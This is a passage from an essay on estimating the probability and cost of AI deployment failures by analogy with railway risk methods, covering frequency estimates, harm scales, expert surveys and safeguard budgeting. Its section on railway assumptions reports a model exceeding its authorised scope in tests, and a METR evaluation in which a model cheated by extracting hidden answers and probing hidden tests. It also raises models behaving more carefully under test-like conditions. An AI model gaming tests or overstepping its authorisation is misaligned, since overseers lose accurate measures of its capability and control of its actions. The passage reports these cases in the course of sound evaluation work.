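Gasiola and colleagues note that a simple frequency estimate gives a failure probability of zero when no failures have been observed, which rewards companies for collecting little data. A Bayesian estimate avoids this by starting from a prior belief about the failure rate. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple version, adds one imaginary failure and one imaginary success to the record, so 10,000 tests without a failure give an estimate of about 1 in 10,000, and 100 give about 1 in 100. *ReSonAte* uses this rule for some of its probabilities. With either the rule or the upper bound, a barely tested deployment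 ranks as riskier than a thoroughly tested one with the same consequences if neither has failed. This order may be wrong, but it directs testing to the deployments about which least is known.

Testing at high load can find rare failures with far fewer tests. Suppose one use in 10,000 involves an unusual input, and the system fails on a tenth of these and never otherwise. The overall failure rate is then 1 in 100,000. Ten thousand randomly chosen tests would have only about a 10% chance of finding any failure. A thousand tests on unusual inputs alone would produce about 100 failures, enough to estimate the 10% rate to within about two percentage points. The analyst can then multiply this rate by the frequency of unusual inputs in the usage logs to estimate the overall failure rate. Needing fewer tests is the strongest practical reason to want a fragility curve for AI, but the method works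 only if testers can recognise difficult inputs in advance.

Asking each question only once can also hide weaknesses. For example, a model might answer 97% of a set of questions correctly on a single try, but only 85% correctly every time over repeated tries and close variants.

The single-try error rate of 3% is the one to use for expected loss, because each real use is normally one try. The consistency score shows how the errors are spread. If the error rate on variants is also 3%, the errors are concentrated in the 15% of questions that the model didn't answer consistently, where one try in five fails. A tester who asked each of those questions once would get a correct answer four times in five and might conclude that the model had no problem with them.

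### Records from real use

The best field data include how much people used the system. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, compares its crashes with the distance its cars have driven. With enough miles, even an absence of crashes is informative. If a type of crash had never happened in 300 million miles of similar driving, the 95% upper bound on its rate would be about one per 100 million miles.

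A rate of injury crashes still misses some failures. If a driverless car enters a road closed for construction and nobody is hurt, the rate doesn't include it. Cars could make this mistake at most of the closures they meet, and the rate would not rise until one of them hit a worker.

Public databases of AI incidents usually don't record how many times each system was used, just as the first fits to the bridge failures left out the bridges that survived. If a database has 50 reports about a chatbot used a billion times and five about a benefits tool used 10,000 times, the reported failure rates are 1 in 20 million for the chatbot and 1 in 2,000 for the tool. Even with an accurate count of uses, the rates would be too low by an unknown amount, because people don't notice or report every failure. The databases are more useful for finding out what can go wrong than for estimating how often it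 does.

Delays in finding failures can also make a new deployment's failure rate look too low. If every failure took two months to find, a three-month-old deployment would show only the failures from its first month. With steady use, dividing those failures by all three months of use would give a third of the true failure rate. An analyst can correct for a known delay by leaving out the most recent uses, but this does not correct for failures that nobody ever finds.

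### Three assumptions of the railway method

The railway method assumes that an asset stays much the same from year to year, but one version of an AI model can fail far more often than the next. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model goes beyond its intended scope when facing a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its public version, exceeded the authorised target in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. GPT-6 Astra's true rate may still be above zero. If the test had 100 cases, the upper bound would be 3%.

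Frequent updates also limit how low a failure rate field data can establish. A deployment with 10,000 uses a month and a new model every three months collects 30,000 uses per model. Even if none of them failed, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about 1 in 10,000. To reduce that bound further, the analyst has to assume that some evidence carries over from one model to the next. That assumption is safer for a minor update than for a new generation.

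The railway method also needs a scale of load that different people can measure in the same way. Task length works reasonably well for software, and the rate of tool faults works for agents, but there is no agreed scale for how unusual a request is. Until there is one, an organisation can compare deployments tested on its own scale but cannot easily use another organisation's curves.

The last assumption is that an asset behaves in a test as it would in service. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. On another, it used intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software. A cheating run that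 passes the automatic check makes the model look more capable than it is. Cheating may also count as a failure itself, since a deployed agent that gets around restrictions could do harm even when it completes the task.

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, argue that behaviour observed in a laboratory is unlikely to show with certainty how a model will behave elsewhere. If a model is more careful in conditions that resemble a test, more testing of the same kind won't remove the error, because the 3/n bound will keep shrinking while the true failure rate in use stays the same. The most direct remedy is to check a random sample of real uses, provided that the reviewers can recognise a failure.

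Because of these problems, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) reject standard calculations of the mean time between failures as insufficient for advanced AI in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. They recommend estimating probabilities in coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude, and writing down the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate. These bands are too crude to choose between two similar chatbots, but they can separate failures with very different frequencies, such as the small errors and the dose errors in the clinical notes.

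## Measuring how bad an AI failure is

To calculate expected loss, an analyst needs to know how much harm a failure would cause as well as how often failures happen. For an AI deployment, much of that harm depends on facts the organisation can look up: whom the system serves, what it may do without approval, and how soon somebody would notice a mistake.

### The parts of a consequence

Some faults go on affecting people until somebody stops them. An analyst can estimate the consequence of such a fault by multiplying four numbers:

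c = r × d × h × t

Here r is the number of people the fault affects per hour, d is the number of hours until somebody stops it, h is the harm to each person per day, and t is the number of days until that harm ends. Suppose an AI agent in a benefits office wrongly stops 50 people's payments an hour. Staff notice after six hours, each person loses $30 a day, and the office takes ten days to restore the payments:

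50 × 6 × $30 × 10 = $90,000

The value of t depends on how reversible the harm is. The office can restore a payment in days, but an injury may last for the rest of a person's life. Permissions limit r × d, the number of people affected. If the agent may stop only 20 payments before a person has to check them, the loss falls to 20 × $30 × 10 = $6,000, even though the model and its error rate are the same.

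The formula assumes that harm builds up evenly over time, but a family that can manage five days without money may lose its home after thirty. Where long interruptions do disproportionately more harm, the analyst should estimate the loss separately for short and long ones.

### One model in two uses

Suppose a hospital uses the same language model in two deployments that read letters about scan appointments. One answers clerks' questions, and the other cancels and rebooks scans by itself. The model misreads the date in one letter in 10,000, and each deployment handles 100,000 letters a year, so each produces ten misread dates a year.

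| | Answers clerks' questions | Rebooks scans by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Who is affected by a misread date | One clerk | One patient |
| Usual harm | Two minutes spent checking the calendar | A phone call to rebook the scan |
| Worst likely harm | The same | A late cancer diagnosis, in one case in 50 |
| Can staff reverse it? | Yes | They can rebook the scan but can't undo the tumour's growth |
| Average loss per misread date | $2 | $4,000 |
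| Expected loss per year | $20 | $40,000 |

The $4,000 estimate is based on an assumed loss of $200,000 from a late diagnosis and excludes the cost of the phone calls. The two deployments use the same model and have the same error rate, but their expected losses differ by a factor of 2,000. A supplier can therefore publish a model's error rate, but can't say how much harm the errors do without knowing how the model is used.

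If a clerk had to approve each change and caught nine mistakes in ten, the agent's expected loss would fall to $4,000 a year, plus the cost of the clerk's time. An analyst can count this check as a lower probability of a harmful failure or as a lower average loss per misread date, but counting it as both would make the deployment look ten times safer than it is.

### Four kinds of scale

An analyst needs a common scale to compare a late diagnosis with a stopped payment, and the choice of scale limits which failures the analyst can rank.

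| Scale | What the analyst must supply | What it can rank |
|---|---|---|
| Money | A price for every kind of harm | Any deployments, and safety measures against their cost |
| Quality-adjusted life years | The loss of health and how long it lasts | Deployments that mainly harm health |
| Ordered classes, such as minor, severe and catastrophic | An order, without distances between the classes | Single failures, but whole deployments only in some cases |
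| Separate scores for each kind of harm | One score for each kind | Pairs in which one deployment is at least as bad on every score |

Measuring harm in money gives the most complete ranking but requires the most judgements. If an analyst values harm by lost earnings, an injury to a rich person counts for more than the same injury to a poor one. A single price for everyone, like the railway's value of preventing a fatality, avoids this.

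A *quality-adjusted life year* (QALY) is one year in full health. Health economists give a year in poorer health a value below 1, usually based on surveys of how people rate different conditions. If a wrong dose leaves a 40-year-old in pain that lowers this value by 0.3 for 40 years, the loss is 12 QALYs. If bad advice gives 5,000 people a rash that lowers it by 0.1 for a week, the loss is 5,000 × 0.1 × 7/365 = 9.6 QALYs, so the wrong dose is worse.

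The railway's weights for injuries would reverse that order. One member of the public who goes straight to hospital counts as a fortieth of a death, while 5,000 people with the slightest injuries count as five deaths. The railway scale classifies an injury by its immediate effects, whereas QALYs also include how long it lasts, so they are the better measure for AI failures that cause lasting illness. Their main drawback is that they give less weight to the death of an 80-year-old than to that of a 20-year-old, which some people consider unjust.

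Scoring each kind of harm separately avoids such trade-offs but leaves most pairs of deployments unranked. If a team scores m unrelated kinds of harm, and no two deployments tie, the chance that one deployment in a pair is worse on every score is 2 × (1/2)^m. That is 50% for two kinds of harm and 0.2% for ten. Among the VA's 215 high-impact uses, ten such scores would rank about 45 of the 23,005 pairs. Real scores would rank more, because a system that can do one kind of serious harm can often do others.

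### Whether rights can have a price

Some harms involve more than injury or financial loss. A Dutch fraud-detection system wrongly identified thousands of families as cheating on childcare benefits. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici et al., 2025) counts the unequal treatment of these families as a harm alongside their financial losses. The European Union's AI Act also covers harm to fundamental rights, which include privacy, non-discrimination and a fair trial.

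Gasiola and colleagues cite legal scholars who could object that measuring the value of a fundamental right is contradictory. A right is meant to protect a person even when many others would gain a little from violating it. If an analyst prices a fair hearing at $50,000, a system that denies one person a hearing and saves a million people ten cents each appears worthwhile. Rights also don't substitute for one another, so better privacy doesn't make up for an unfair trial.

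Lawmakers and courts already compare rights. Gasiola and colleagues point out that EU law bans systems that infer workers' emotions but allows them for medical or safety reasons, so legislators weighed one interest against another. The European Court of Human Rights treats the ban on torture as absolute but lets governments restrict privacy or free expression if the restriction is proportionate, which gives a partial order of rights. Courts also assign monetary values to violations. The European Court can award compensation for distress, and employment tribunals in England and Wales use three bands of payment for the hurt that discrimination causes. In the childcare case, the Dutch government offered wronged parents at least €30,000 each, though that sum covered financial problems as well as unfair treatment.

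These payments don't fully answer the objection. A court that awards €30,000 is compensating someone for a violation, not permitting others to commit one for that amount. Many victims never sue, and awards for similar violations differ between countries. The objection is therefore strong when a team uses a price to decide that a violation is acceptable, but much weaker when the team uses it to decide which deployment to make safer first, because leaving rights out of that calculation in effect values them at zero.

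A team can often rank deployments without putting an exact dollar value on each harm. Suppose that each year a benefits tool wrongly refuses 40 people and a shopping assistant causes $500,000 of ordinary losses. The benefits tool ranks first if a wrongful refusal is worse than a loss of $500,000/40 = $12,500. The team only has to decide whether it is, and people who disagree about the exact value may still be able to agree on that.

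### AI Harmonics: ranking by order alone

Vei and colleagues try to rank harms without assigning them prices. They argue that numerical severity ratings are often arbitrary, and cite evidence that curators of one AI incident database often rated the same incident differently. Their method, AI Harmonics, needs only an order of severity and a set of recorded incidents.

The incidents come from AIAAIC, a public repository of AI incidents and controversies. In March and April 2024, experts recorded the kind of harm in each incident and the group that suffered it, producing 816 annotations. Vei and colleagues then ranked the nine groups from least to most severe: artists, subjects of the system, businesses, investors, workers, users, vulnerable groups, government, and the general public.

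For each kind of harm, they calculate the share of annotations that falls on each group and draw a curve of severity rank against the cumulative share. The score is the area under the curve, which simplifies to:

AIH = (r̄ − 1/2)/M

Here r̄ is the average rank of the groups harmed and M is the number of groups, which is nine. Political and economic harms score highest, at 0.85, because their average rank is about 8.2, between the ranks of government and the general public. Physical and psychological harms both score 0.73. Loss of autonomy scores 0.53, and financial and business harm scores lowest, at 0.51.

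In this application, severity depends only on who was harmed. A bruise, a fatal injury and damage to reputation all count equally if they happen to the same user. The scores also leave out how often each kind of harm occurs, so they are closer to a measure of who is harmed than to an expected loss. The human rights and civil liberties category had the highest counts, with 40 annotations for vulnerable groups and 39 for users, but scored only 0.67.

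Vei and colleagues call their order of groups illustrative, and they tested how much it matters. They swapped neighbouring groups at random, up to five times, and the ranking of harms hardly changed, with rank correlations of at least 0.97. But reversing an order of nine groups takes 36 such swaps, so five is a mild test. They also calculated the highest and lowest scores each kind of harm could get under any order. Political and economic harm ranges from 0.13 to 0.86, and financial harm from 0.35 to 0.67. Some order of the groups would therefore put political and economic harm, now ranked first, below financial harm, now ranked last.

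Vei and colleagues avoid choosing numbers for the groups, but averaging the ranks in effect numbers them from one to nine. This treats each step as equally large, so harm split evenly between the first and ninth groups scores the same as harm that falls entirely on the fifth. If harm to the ninth group were a thousand times as serious as harm to the fifth, the two cases should have very different scores.

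### What 272 experts expected

Incident records also can't cover disasters that haven't happened, so researchers have asked experts about them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 people from 37 countries about 24 risks, ranging from loss of privacy to AI systems that pursue their own goals. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and can revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. Experts judged severity only for risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

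For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, assuming that nobody took new precautions specific to AI. The scale covers ten kinds of harm, including the three shown here:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Harm to democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations |
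| 2. Minor | Severe injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse |

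If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the survey, told the experts to use the highest level that applied. The table therefore treats many different harms as equally bad, such as systematic voter suppression and up to 99 casualties. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that entries at the same level may not be equivalent, and that a loss of $50 billion falls between two levels. The severe level is also very wide, since it includes both 200 deaths and 900,000.

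The experts' average estimates gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. With "pragmatic and cost-effective" precautions, only five risks stayed above 10%, but all 24 stayed at 5% or more.

A loss of $100 billion or a worldwide loss of privacy also counts as catastrophic, so these figures don't mean a 10% chance of a million deaths from each risk. One disaster could also belong to several of the 18 risk categories, so their chances can't simply be combined. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18 = 85%, but Saeri and colleagues warn against reading the results as a high chance of at least one.

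The estimates may also be too high. The panelists are AI risk specialists, some of whom volunteered, and Saeri and colleagues note that such experts often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but for a much worse event, such as 800 million deaths. This difference in definition explains an unknown part of the gap.

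Asking people directly for their priorities gives a different order again. When all the experts chose the three risks that most concerned them, overreliance on AI came eighth, although it was only 20th by average severity. For this question, they could choose risks outside their own field and give weight to harms that the scale measures poorly.

### How the numbering of levels changes the order

Turning five levels into one score requires a number for each level. MIT FutureTech's chart of the survey results, *Severity × Likelihood*, uses two measures. One is the average level, with the levels numbered 1 to 5. The other is the chance of substantial harm or worse, which is the same as averaging with the levels numbered 0, 0, 1, 1, 1.

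The chart's explanation includes an example, called risk A here, with chances of 20%, 30%, 30%, 15% and 5% for the five levels. Compare it with a hypothetical risk B, with chances of 50%, 10%, 10%, 10% and 20%:

| Numbers given to the five levels | Risk A | Risk B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | A |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2.55 | 2.40 | A |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 10 | 2.80 | 3.40 | B |
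| $1,000, $100,000, $10 million, $1 billion, $1 trillion | $50 billion | $200 billion | B |

The order changes because A is more likely to cause at least substantial harm, while B is more likely to cause at least severe harm. An analyst can rank two deployments from ordered classes alone only when one is at least as likely as the other to reach each level or worse. That deployment then never ranks below the other, whatever increasing numbers the analyst assigns to the classes.

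Numbering the levels 1 to 5 gives far too little weight to catastrophes if the aim is to estimate expected loss. A risk certain to be severe (4) has the same average level as one with even odds of being substantial (3) or catastrophic (5). With the dollar values in the table, the first has an expected loss of $1 billion and the second $500 billion. Losses increase by a factor of roughly 100 or more from each level to the next, so averaging the level numbers is like averaging the logarithms of the losses.

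The survey's own results show the effect. Raising the number for a catastrophe from 5 to 10 adds five times the chance of catastrophe to each average, so the new scores follow directly from the published figures:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophic harm | Average level, catastrophe = 5 | Average level, catastrophe = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 3.49 | 4.57 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 3.49 | 4.54 |
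| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 3.49 | 4.32 |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 3.47 | 4.37 |
| False information | 12.8% | 3.44 | 4.08 |

These five have the highest average levels in the survey. Three of them tie at 3.49 with the original numbers, but using the higher number for catastrophe breaks the tie and moves concentration of power above competition. Environmental harm isn't among the five, but the trade news site PPC Land reports that the experts gave it a 17% chance of being catastrophic. By that measure it ranks well above false information.

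Using the dollar values would rank the risks almost entirely by their chance of catastrophe, but those chances are uncertain. The 95% interval is 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities and 12.1% to 24.8% for concentration of power, so the survey doesn't firmly establish which is more likely to be catastrophic.

A hospital can't use this ranking for its own systems, because the ranking includes competition between developers, which a hospital doesn't deploy. But it could use the method by asking its clinicians and engineers to divide 100 points among levels of harm for each deployment. Ideally, it would write down a typical loss for each level before seeing the answers, so that nobody can choose the losses to suit a favourite project.

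### Tests that grade errors by harm

Many AI tests count errors without measuring how much harm they would cause. In a pass-or-fail test such as METR's, an agent that stops with an error message and one that deletes the user's files would both fail.

Medical researchers have built a test that also grades severity. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Liang and colleagues (2025) took 100 real cases, across ten specialties, in which primary care doctors had consulted specialists. They listed 4,249 possible actions for these cases and collected 12,747 expert annotations, an average of three per action. They then measured how often 31 language models gave harmful advice on these cases and how severe the harm could be.

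According to PPC Land, the best models made 12 to 15 severe errors per 100 cases, and the worst made more than 40. PPC Land also reports severely harmful recommendations in up to 22.2% of cases. The two figures are compatible if some cases contained several severe errors. How the errors are spread across patients affects expected loss, since two dangerous recommendations to one patient may do less harm than one each to two patients. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones.

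Ranking models by severe errors can reverse a ranking by all errors. Suppose model A makes 50 errors in 100 cases, 30 of them severe, and model B makes 80, of which 13 are severe. If a severe error costs $10,000 and any other error $100:

Model A: (30 × $10,000) + (20 × $100) = $302,000

Model B: (13 × $10,000) + (67 × $100) = $136,700

Model B makes 60% more errors but causes less than half the loss. A hospital that chose by accuracy alone would pick model A.

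A severity-graded test measures only the harm that advice could do, and the actual harm also depends on how often people follow it. If doctors reject four-fifths of model B's severely harmful recommendations, they follow 2.6 per 100 cases. If patients use the model at home and follow half of these recommendations, the figure is 6.5. The analyst therefore has to adjust the test result for each deployment.

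An organisation could grade its own errors in the same way, by having reviewers assign a sample of them to classes of harm, but the sample may miss the worst ones. If 200 randomly chosen errors include no severe ones, up to about 1.5% of all errors could still be severe. If a severe error does 1,000 times as much harm as a minor one, and the rest are minor, that 1.5% would cause 94% of the total loss. Reviewers can also work out the worst the system could do with its permissions. For example, an agent that can refund customers at most $500 a day can't lose more than that in daily refunds, even if its error rate is unknown.

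## From ranking risks to choosing safety investments

Estimates of probability and consequence show where an organisation expects to lose most. To decide how to spend money on safety, the organisation also has to know what each possible safeguard costs and how much of the expected loss it would prevent. Spending on the largest risk may be a poor choice if every way of reducing it is expensive.

### Five fictional deployments

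This example uses invented numbers for an organisation with five AI deployments. The expected loss in the last column is the number of failures per year times the loss per failure.

| Deployment | Uses per year | Chance of harmful failure per use | Failures per year | Loss per failure | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop chatbot | 10 million | 1 in 100 | 100,000 | €5 | €0.5 million |
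| Legal summariser | 1 million | 3 in 1,000 | 3,000 | €200 | €0.6 million |
| Coding agent | 200,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 200 | €20,000 | €4 million |
| Clinical triage tool | 500,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 50 | €300,000 | €15 million |
| Water-plant agent | 20,000 | 1 in 1 million | 0.02 | €500 million | €10 million |

The table lists the deployments from the highest chance of failure to the lowest, and ranking them by expected loss nearly reverses that order. Of the ten possible pairs, only the triage tool and the water-plant agent stay in the same order. The rankings differ because the loss per failure varies by a factor of 100 million, while the chance of failure varies by a factor of only 10,000. Counting failures per year instead of per use gives the same order as the table. The chatbot and the summariser produce 99.8% of the failures but less than 4% of the expected loss.

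### A probability that may be wrong by a factor of ten

The evidence for these five estimates would differ greatly in quality. The triage tool fails about 50 times a year, so one year of records would establish its failure rate to within about 30% either way, provided reviewers found every failure. The water-plant agent would fail about once in 50 years, so its probability has to come from simulation or engineers' judgement. Suppose the true figure could be ten times lower or ten times higher:

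| Water-plant agent's chance of failure per use | Expected loss per year | Rank among the five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | €1 million | Third |
| 1 in 1 million | €10 million | Second |
| 1 in 100,000 | €100 million | First |

If the three values are equally likely, the mean loss is (1 + 10 + 100)/3 = €37 million a year. The agent then ranks first, although its middle value puts it second.

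The mean is the right figure both for a group of agents and for a single one. If 300 such agents were split evenly among the three failure rates, with no way to tell them apart, together they would lose an average of €11.1 billion a year, or €37 million each. A budget based on the middle value would allow for only €3 billion. For a single agent, the chance that its next use fails is the average of the three possible chances, 3.7 in a million. Multiplying that by the number of uses a year and the loss per failure also gives €37 million.

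The result depends heavily on how likely the high value is. If the low and high values each have probability q, the mean loss in millions of euros is:

q × 1 + (1 − 2q) × 10 + q × 100 = 10 + 81q

This exceeds the triage tool's €15 million once q is above about 6%. Whoever proposes the high value can therefore strongly influence the ranking, and should have to explain what would make that value true. A smoother, lognormal distribution gives a somewhat lower answer. If there is a 90% chance that the true value is within a factor of ten of the middle value, the mean is 2.7 times the middle value, or about €27 million.

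Analysts should use the mean for every deployment. If the triage tool's failure rate were just as uncertain, its mean loss would rise to €55.5 million and it would rank first again. Using the mean moves a deployment up the ranking only when its estimate is less certain than the others, as estimates for rare failures usually are.

### What each safeguard buys

The *benefit-cost ratio* of a safety measure is the expected loss it removes divided by its cost. Its *net benefit* is the expected loss it removes minus its cost. Railway researchers measure benefits in the same way. Liu (2013), for example, treats the benefit of preventing broken rails as the reduction in expected loss from derailments.

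Suppose the organisation can buy one safeguard for each deployment:

| Deployment and safeguard | Cost per year | Share of loss removed | Loss removed per year | Benefit-cost ratio | Net benefit per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop chatbot: automatic check of quoted prices | €0.05 million | 50% | €0.25 million | 5 | €0.2 million |
| Legal summariser: second reader for some summaries | €0.3 million | 50% | €0.3 million | 1 | €0 |
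| Coding agent: approval before changes go live | €0.4 million | 75% | €3 million | 7.5 | €2.6 million |
| Clinical triage tool: nurse checks every case | €10 million | 60% | €9 million | 0.9 | −€1 million |
| Water-plant agent: physical limits on chemical doses | €2 million | 90% | €9 million | 4.5 | €7 million |

The triage tool has the largest central estimate of expected loss, but its safeguard has the lowest return, at 90 cents per euro spent. The chatbot has the smallest expected loss, and its safeguard has the second-highest return.

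A low ratio is a reason to look for a cheaper safeguard before accepting the risk. Suppose the nurses, at €20 a case, checked only the 10% of cases in which the tool was least certain, and still caught half the failures a full check would catch. That would cost €1 million and prevent €4.5 million of loss, a ratio of 4.5. The law may also require a measure that costs more than its benefit is worth. The nurses' full check costs about 1.1 times its benefit. If all the benefit were safety, a British railway company could hardly call that cost grossly disproportionate, so it would probably have to adopt the measure.

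With a budget of €2.45 million, the organisation can buy the safeguards for the coding agent, the chatbot and the water-plant agent. These safeguards remove €12.25 million of expected loss, about 41% of the total. Spending the same money on having nurses check a random quarter of the triage cases would remove about €2.2 million.

Buying in order of benefit-cost ratio works at this budget because the three best safeguards use up the money exactly. With €2 million, the same procedure doesn't find the best set of purchases. The organisation would buy the safeguards for the coding agent and the chatbot, be unable to afford the one for the water plant, and spend €0.3 million on the summariser. These purchases remove €3.55 million of loss, whereas the water-plant safeguard alone removes €9 million. When one item takes up much of the budget, an analyst has to compare whole sets of purchases.

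The ratio also shows how much an expected loss can be overestimated before the safeguard costs more than it saves. For the water-plant agent, that is a factor of 4.5. At the lowest of the three failure rates, its €2 million safeguard would remove only €0.9 million of expected loss. At the mean loss of €37 million, the safeguard's ratio is about 17, the highest of the five.

### When better evidence is worth more than a safeguard

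The organisation could also pay for a study before buying anything. A study helps with this choice only if its result could change what the organisation buys, so large uncertainty alone doesn't justify one.

The water-plant safeguard has a net benefit of −€1.1 million at the lowest failure rate, €7 million at the middle one and €88 million at the highest. The average is €31.3 million, so without a study the organisation should buy the safeguard. A study that revealed the exact failure rate would change that decision only if the rate were the lowest of the three, in which case it would save the organisation €1.1 million. The chance of this is one in three, so the study is worth at most €0.37 million, a limit that decision analysts call the *expected value of perfect information*. This is less than a fifth of the safeguard's cost, even though the highest failure rate is 100 times the lowest.

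Real tests would be worth even less. Suppose engineers ran 300,000 realistic simulated uses without a failure. The highest of the three rates would then be unlikely, and reweighting the rates by how well each predicts that result would reduce the mean loss from €37 million to about €7.6 million. The agent would drop from first to second place, but the organisation should still buy the safeguard, because it pays for itself whenever the expected loss exceeds about €2.2 million. After 3 million runs without a failure, the mean loss would be about €1.6 million and the safeguard would no longer be worthwhile, but at €1 a run, those tests would cost more than a year of the safeguard.

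Evidence is worth more where a decision is close. Suppose the triage tool's failure rate is well known, but the average harm per failure is equally likely to be €100,000, €300,000 or €500,000. The net benefit of having nurses check every case is then −€7 million, −€1 million or €5 million. The average is −€1 million, so without a study the organisation should not buy the check. A perfect study has a one-in-three chance of revealing that the check would gain €5 million, so it is worth up to €1.67 million. If the study costs €0.5 million, its net value is €1.17 million, far more than the net benefit of the safeguards for the chatbot and the summariser. This assumes the organisation could find €10 million for the nurses. With only €2.45 million to spend, it couldn't act on the result, and the money would be better spent on safeguards.

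*Required accuracy of information when determining optimal railway intervention programmes* applies similar reasoning to a railway line in Switzerland. It calculates how far each input can vary while the chosen programme of work stays close to the best one. An engineer could then collect better data only for inputs whose plausible errors go beyond that range. The study varies one input at a time, so two errors that are harmless separately could together change the best programme.

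### How railways rank interventions

Papathanasiou and Adey (2020), in *Identifying the Input Uncertainties to Quantify When Prioritizing Railway Assets*, rank track sections, switches and bridges by the net benefit of working on them. They trace each risk through a chain of events. For a bridge, the chain might start with a 25-year, 50-year or 100-year flood, which can cause no, minor or severe damage. The damage may then leave the line open, slow trains to below 40 kilometres an hour or close it. The chain ends with repairs, disruption to traffic and possibly an accident. This method combines fragility and loss in the same way as the scour analysis, but uses a few distinct levels instead of a continuous fragility curve.

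They gave each uncertain input a best, a low and a high estimate, then recalculated the ranking with the low and high values and with random values drawn from a distribution based on all three. Some inputs could change which assets came first, while others mainly reordered the bottom of the list or made so little difference that the best estimate was good enough. In one reported test, 24 assets changed rank, but all of them were assets on which the work wasn't worth its cost. Every asset with a positive net benefit kept its place, including the three with a net benefit above €100,000 (two bridges and a section of track).

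The water-plant agent's failure rate can change which deployment comes first. If the chatbot's loss per failure were €6.25 instead of €5, the chatbot would overtake the summariser at the bottom of the list, but this would not affect what the organisation buys with €2.45 million. An analyst can therefore keep the chatbot's estimate as it is and concentrate on the water plant and the cost of its safeguard.

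Stipanovic, Bukhsh and colleagues (2021), in *A Multiobjective Decision-Making Model for Risk-Based Maintenance Scheduling of Railway Earthworks*, combined several aims in one score. They started with 3,404 slopes on the Irish rail network and removed those that were already reliable enough or too far from the track to matter, which left 190. For each remaining slope, they scored the gain in reliability from a suitable repair, the repair's average annual cost and the cost of passenger delays during the work. The gain in reliability got 50% of the weight and the two costs got 25% each.

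Clearing vegetation took nine of the top ten places because it is cheap and makes slopes much more reliable. The slope with the largest gain in reliability ranked only 20th because its repair was expensive. The slope with the most expensive repair ranked 94th, near the middle, because the repair would help a great deal. One slope needed only vegetation clearance, at about €280 a year, but ranked 186th because the work would cause more than €850,000 of delays. Safeguards for AI can have similar side effects. Requiring a person to approve every action may cost little in wages but hold up thousands of users.

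The model doesn't measure how much a repair reduces expected loss. It measures reliability with an index, the average margin of safety divided by its standard deviation, and equal gains on this index can mean very different reductions in the chance of failure. Raising a slope's index from 0.5 to 4 reduces that chance from about 31% to almost zero, while raising it from 1.5 to 5 reduces it from about 7% to almost zero, but the model counts both as a gain of 3.5. The score also includes the delays caused by repairing a slope but not the delays or deaths caused by its collapse. Heavy traffic can therefore lower a slope's rank, although it usually makes a collapse worse.

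Irish Rail's own tool does include consequences. According to an article from the professional body Engineers Ireland, it calculates the probability of failure for each of 3,700 earthworks, estimates whether the material would reach the track, and accounts for the number and speed of passing trains. Engineers tested it on inspection data collected before several slopes failed unexpectedly, and it rated those slopes critical. That is encouraging, but a tool that rated every slope critical would also have passed this test, and the article doesn't report how many slopes that never failed were rated critical.

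Engineers Ireland also gives the rule of thumb that emergency repairs cost ten times as much as preventive ones. If repair costs were the only loss, preventive work would pay for itself only on slopes with more than a 10% chance of failing during the lifetime of the work. Counting deaths and delays as well lowers that threshold. An organisation could make the same calculation for an AI deployment by comparing the cost of a safeguard with the cost of investigating a failure, compensating people and restoring the service.

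### Why a priority list can choose the wrong set

A ranked list assigns each safeguard a fixed value, regardless of what else the organisation buys. Cox (2009) argues in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?* that when the benefits of different safeguards are uncertain and correlated, buying from the top of the list until the money runs out does not achieve the greatest reduction in risk. He recommends choosing the whole set together, as an investor chooses a portfolio.

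Suppose safeguards A and B each cost €1 million and have a 50% chance of removing €10 million of loss. Both rely on the same untested method of detecting errors, so they either both work or both fail. Safeguard C costs the same and has an independent 50% chance of removing €9 million. Ranking the safeguards by the average loss each removes puts A and B first. Together they remove an average of €10 million, with a 50% chance of removing nothing. A and C remove an average of €9.5 million, with only a 25% chance of removing nothing. A cautious organisation could reasonably prefer A and C, but it could not identify that pair from separate scores, which don't account for safeguards failing together.

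An organisation that cares only about average loss should still choose A and B, because correlation doesn't change the average of a sum. This version of Cox's argument therefore works only if the organisation is willing to give up some average benefit for more certainty.

Overlap between measures is a problem even for an organisation that cares only about the average. Suppose an automatic checker could also remove 50% of the triage tool's expected loss. On their own, the nurses remove €9 million and the checker €7.5 million. These add up to €16.5 million, more than the total expected loss of €15 million. If the two catch errors independently, the nurses miss 40% and the checker misses half of those, so 20% of the loss remains and the pair removes €12 million. If the checker catches only errors the nurses would catch anyway, it adds nothing and the pair removes €9 million.

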